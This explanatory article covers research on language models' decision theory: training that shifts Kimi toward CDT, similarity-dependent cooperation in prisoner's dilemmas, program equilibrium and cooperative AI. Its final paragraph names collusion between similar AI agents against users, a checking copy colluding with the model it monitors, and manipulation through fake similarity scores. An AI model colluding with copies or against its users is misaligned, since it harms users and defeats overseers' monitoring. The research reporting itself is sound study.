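Researchers gave the language model Kimi K2.6 various stories with the structure of a twin prisoner's dilemma, such as one in which two copies of the model run market stalls and each must hold or cut its prices. Each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1. For each story, the researchers sampled 16 answers and graded each by its average score against the other 15.

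Suppose 8 of the 16 cooperate. A cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, so its grade is

(7 × 1 − 8 × 1) / 15 ≈ −0.07

A defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors, so its grade is

(8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 ≈ 1.07

The group's average is 0.5. Training makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. Whenever the group contains both cooperating and defecting answers, the defecting ones are above the average, so the model learns to defect. It ends up with 0, although it would get 1 if it always cooperated. As in Newcomb's problem, the method compares actions while holding fixed the behaviour that training is meant to change.

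Training also changed what Kimi said about decision theory in general. After 70 steps, it was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. On the attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. Kimi said it was irrational to cooperate with a twin in none of 20 attempts before training, and in 18 afterwards. But it did not apply this view consistently. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in this dilemma, it still answered "no" every time, and usually reasoned its way to agreeing that cooperation is rational.

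The researchers chose this set-up to make the effect easy to detect. They don't expect companies to train on such pure cases, and they think further training could easily remove the effect. The trend towards EDT in newer models suggests that whatever multi-agent training companies already do has not been strong enough to reverse it. But the experiment shows that developers can change a model's decision theory without meaning to, which bears on whether AI systems will all converge on the same one.

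### Telling models that they are alike

Kundu and colleagues tested language models' behaviour instead of their opinions. They told each model that its partner in a game made decisions somewhere from 0% to 100% like its own, and asked it to maximise its own points. The main game was a prisoner's dilemma with Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and otherwise 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator). The researchers sampled each decision ten times. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

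| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | none at 0%, with a sudden change to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | the same range, but a gradual change |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | none at 0%, and full cooperation by 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | a peak of 70% when similarity is 80%, then a fall to zero |
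| GPT-5.4 mini | none at any level |
| GPT-4o | a mixture at every level, with a slow rise |

There is a good argument for switching near these levels. If the partner follows the model's choice with probability s and otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 2s and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. Most models' written reasoning used this interpretation. In a few models' reasoning, a partner who doesn't follow the model's choice makes the opposite one, which raises the value of defecting to 3 − 2s and the threshold to 75%.

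The models also responded sensibly when the payoffs changed. If mutual cooperation pays 5 and a lone defector gets 6, the threshold under the first interpretation falls to 20%. With payoffs of 10 and 11, it falls to 10%. In these versions, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated nearly all the time once the stated similarity reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. A general tendency to be nice to similar partners would not explain this pattern as well.

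Kundu and colleagues formalized the calculation as the similarity equilibrium. A strategy is stable if no player would gain by changing it, assuming each other player makes the same change with probability b. If b is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which is where a value-based learner playing its copy would settle. If b is 1, the players choose whatever common strategy is best for all of them. Some games have no stable strategy for values in between. In the prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation is the only stable strategy when b is above one half, whereas a follower of CDT would defect at any b. Kundu and colleagues intend the concept to describe what models do, and doubt that they can settle whether an ideal agent should reason this way.

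The models' written reasoning mostly supports this account. A separate language model searched that reasoning for 17 kinds of consideration. Self-interest was important throughout, and concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. The argument that a like-minded player will reach the same decision became more common as similarity rose, and appeared in up to 96% of cases. Like a CDT agent in the twin prisoner's dilemma, Haiku sometimes accepted that its partner was identical and concluded that both would therefore see that defection is the dominant choice.

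Several other results show that the models don't examine the link between the two players very carefully. Kundu and colleagues sometimes told the models that the similarity score came from a particular test, such as moral dilemmas, personality questions or the Newcomb-like dataset, but the choice of test made little difference. Gemini and Haiku also responded to the score in two control conditions, where it compared random coin tosses or die rolls unrelated to either model. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored these scores, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

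Cooperation also depended on how the instructions were worded. When they described how different the players were instead of how similar, Haiku stopped cooperating altogether, and Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero. The models did worse in three-player games. In one, each player could contribute to a common fund, and the theoretical threshold was again 50%, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Haiku never contributed.

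Several of these models can reason about linked decisions, and the changes in payoffs suggest that they use such reasoning. But they often accept the link because of a label alone. FDT requires a shared decision procedure, and a score based on coin tosses is no better evidence of one than eye colour was in Levinstein and Soares's example. The written reasoning may not fully explain the behaviour, since Gemini also cooperated at high similarity when it had to answer without reasoning first.

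Kundu and colleagues compared five models' answers to 150 questions from each of four tests, then had the models play the game using the resulting similarity scores. An average payoff of 1 means that everyone defects, and 2 means that everyone cooperates. Scores from moral questions led to an average payoff of 1.73. Scores from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions, led to only 1.02, because the models' answers differed so much. When the models instead judged their own similarity after reading one another's answers and explanations, the average for the exam rose to 1.62, because they judged themselves to be much more alike than their answers showed.

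### Programs that read each other's code

Another line of research began with programs that receive each other's source code before they play. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz gave this idea its standard form in 2004 and called it "program equilibrium". The simplest cooperative program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it, but adding a single space to one of two copies makes both defect.

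Researchers around MIRI found a more flexible program that uses Löb's theorem, the result behind the spurious proofs in the $5 and $10 problem. The program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Let P be the sentence "both programs cooperate". If P is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates and will therefore cooperate, which makes P true. The programs' logic can prove this implication from their code, so by Löb's theorem P is provable and both programs cooperate. This works even if the two programs are written differently. Against an opponent that always defects, the program finds no proof and defects too. Critch's 2016 paper extended this kind of cooperation to programs with limited time for their proofs.

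Nobody can yet prove such things about a large neural network. In 2023 Oesterheld and colleagues replaced the code with a single number that measures how much the two players' policies differ. In their model, each player submits a policy that decides what to do based on that number. They assumed a trustworthy number was available, and Kundu and colleagues set out to construct one. This is a practical version of Beckstead's question to MIRI about how closely another agent must resemble you. The experiments use a number where FDT needs a theory of logical counterfactuals, but a number from a questionnaire doesn't measure whether two models share the reasoning that matters in the game.

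This research now belongs to cooperative AI, a field that studies how AI systems with different goals can reach outcomes that benefit them all. Its other methods include repeated play, reputations, mediators and binding contracts, none of which requires an unusual decision theory. In a rough comparison, models using scores from moral or personality questions recovered about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation, slightly more than with mediation. Models did best when they judged one another's explanations on a personality test, recovering 80%, about as much as with contracts.

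Cooperation between AI systems is not always good for people. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might collude against their users or third parties, and that someone could manipulate agents by giving them fake similarity scores. A company that uses one copy of a model to check another's work would not want the two to collude, but FDT would recommend it if both copies stood to gain.
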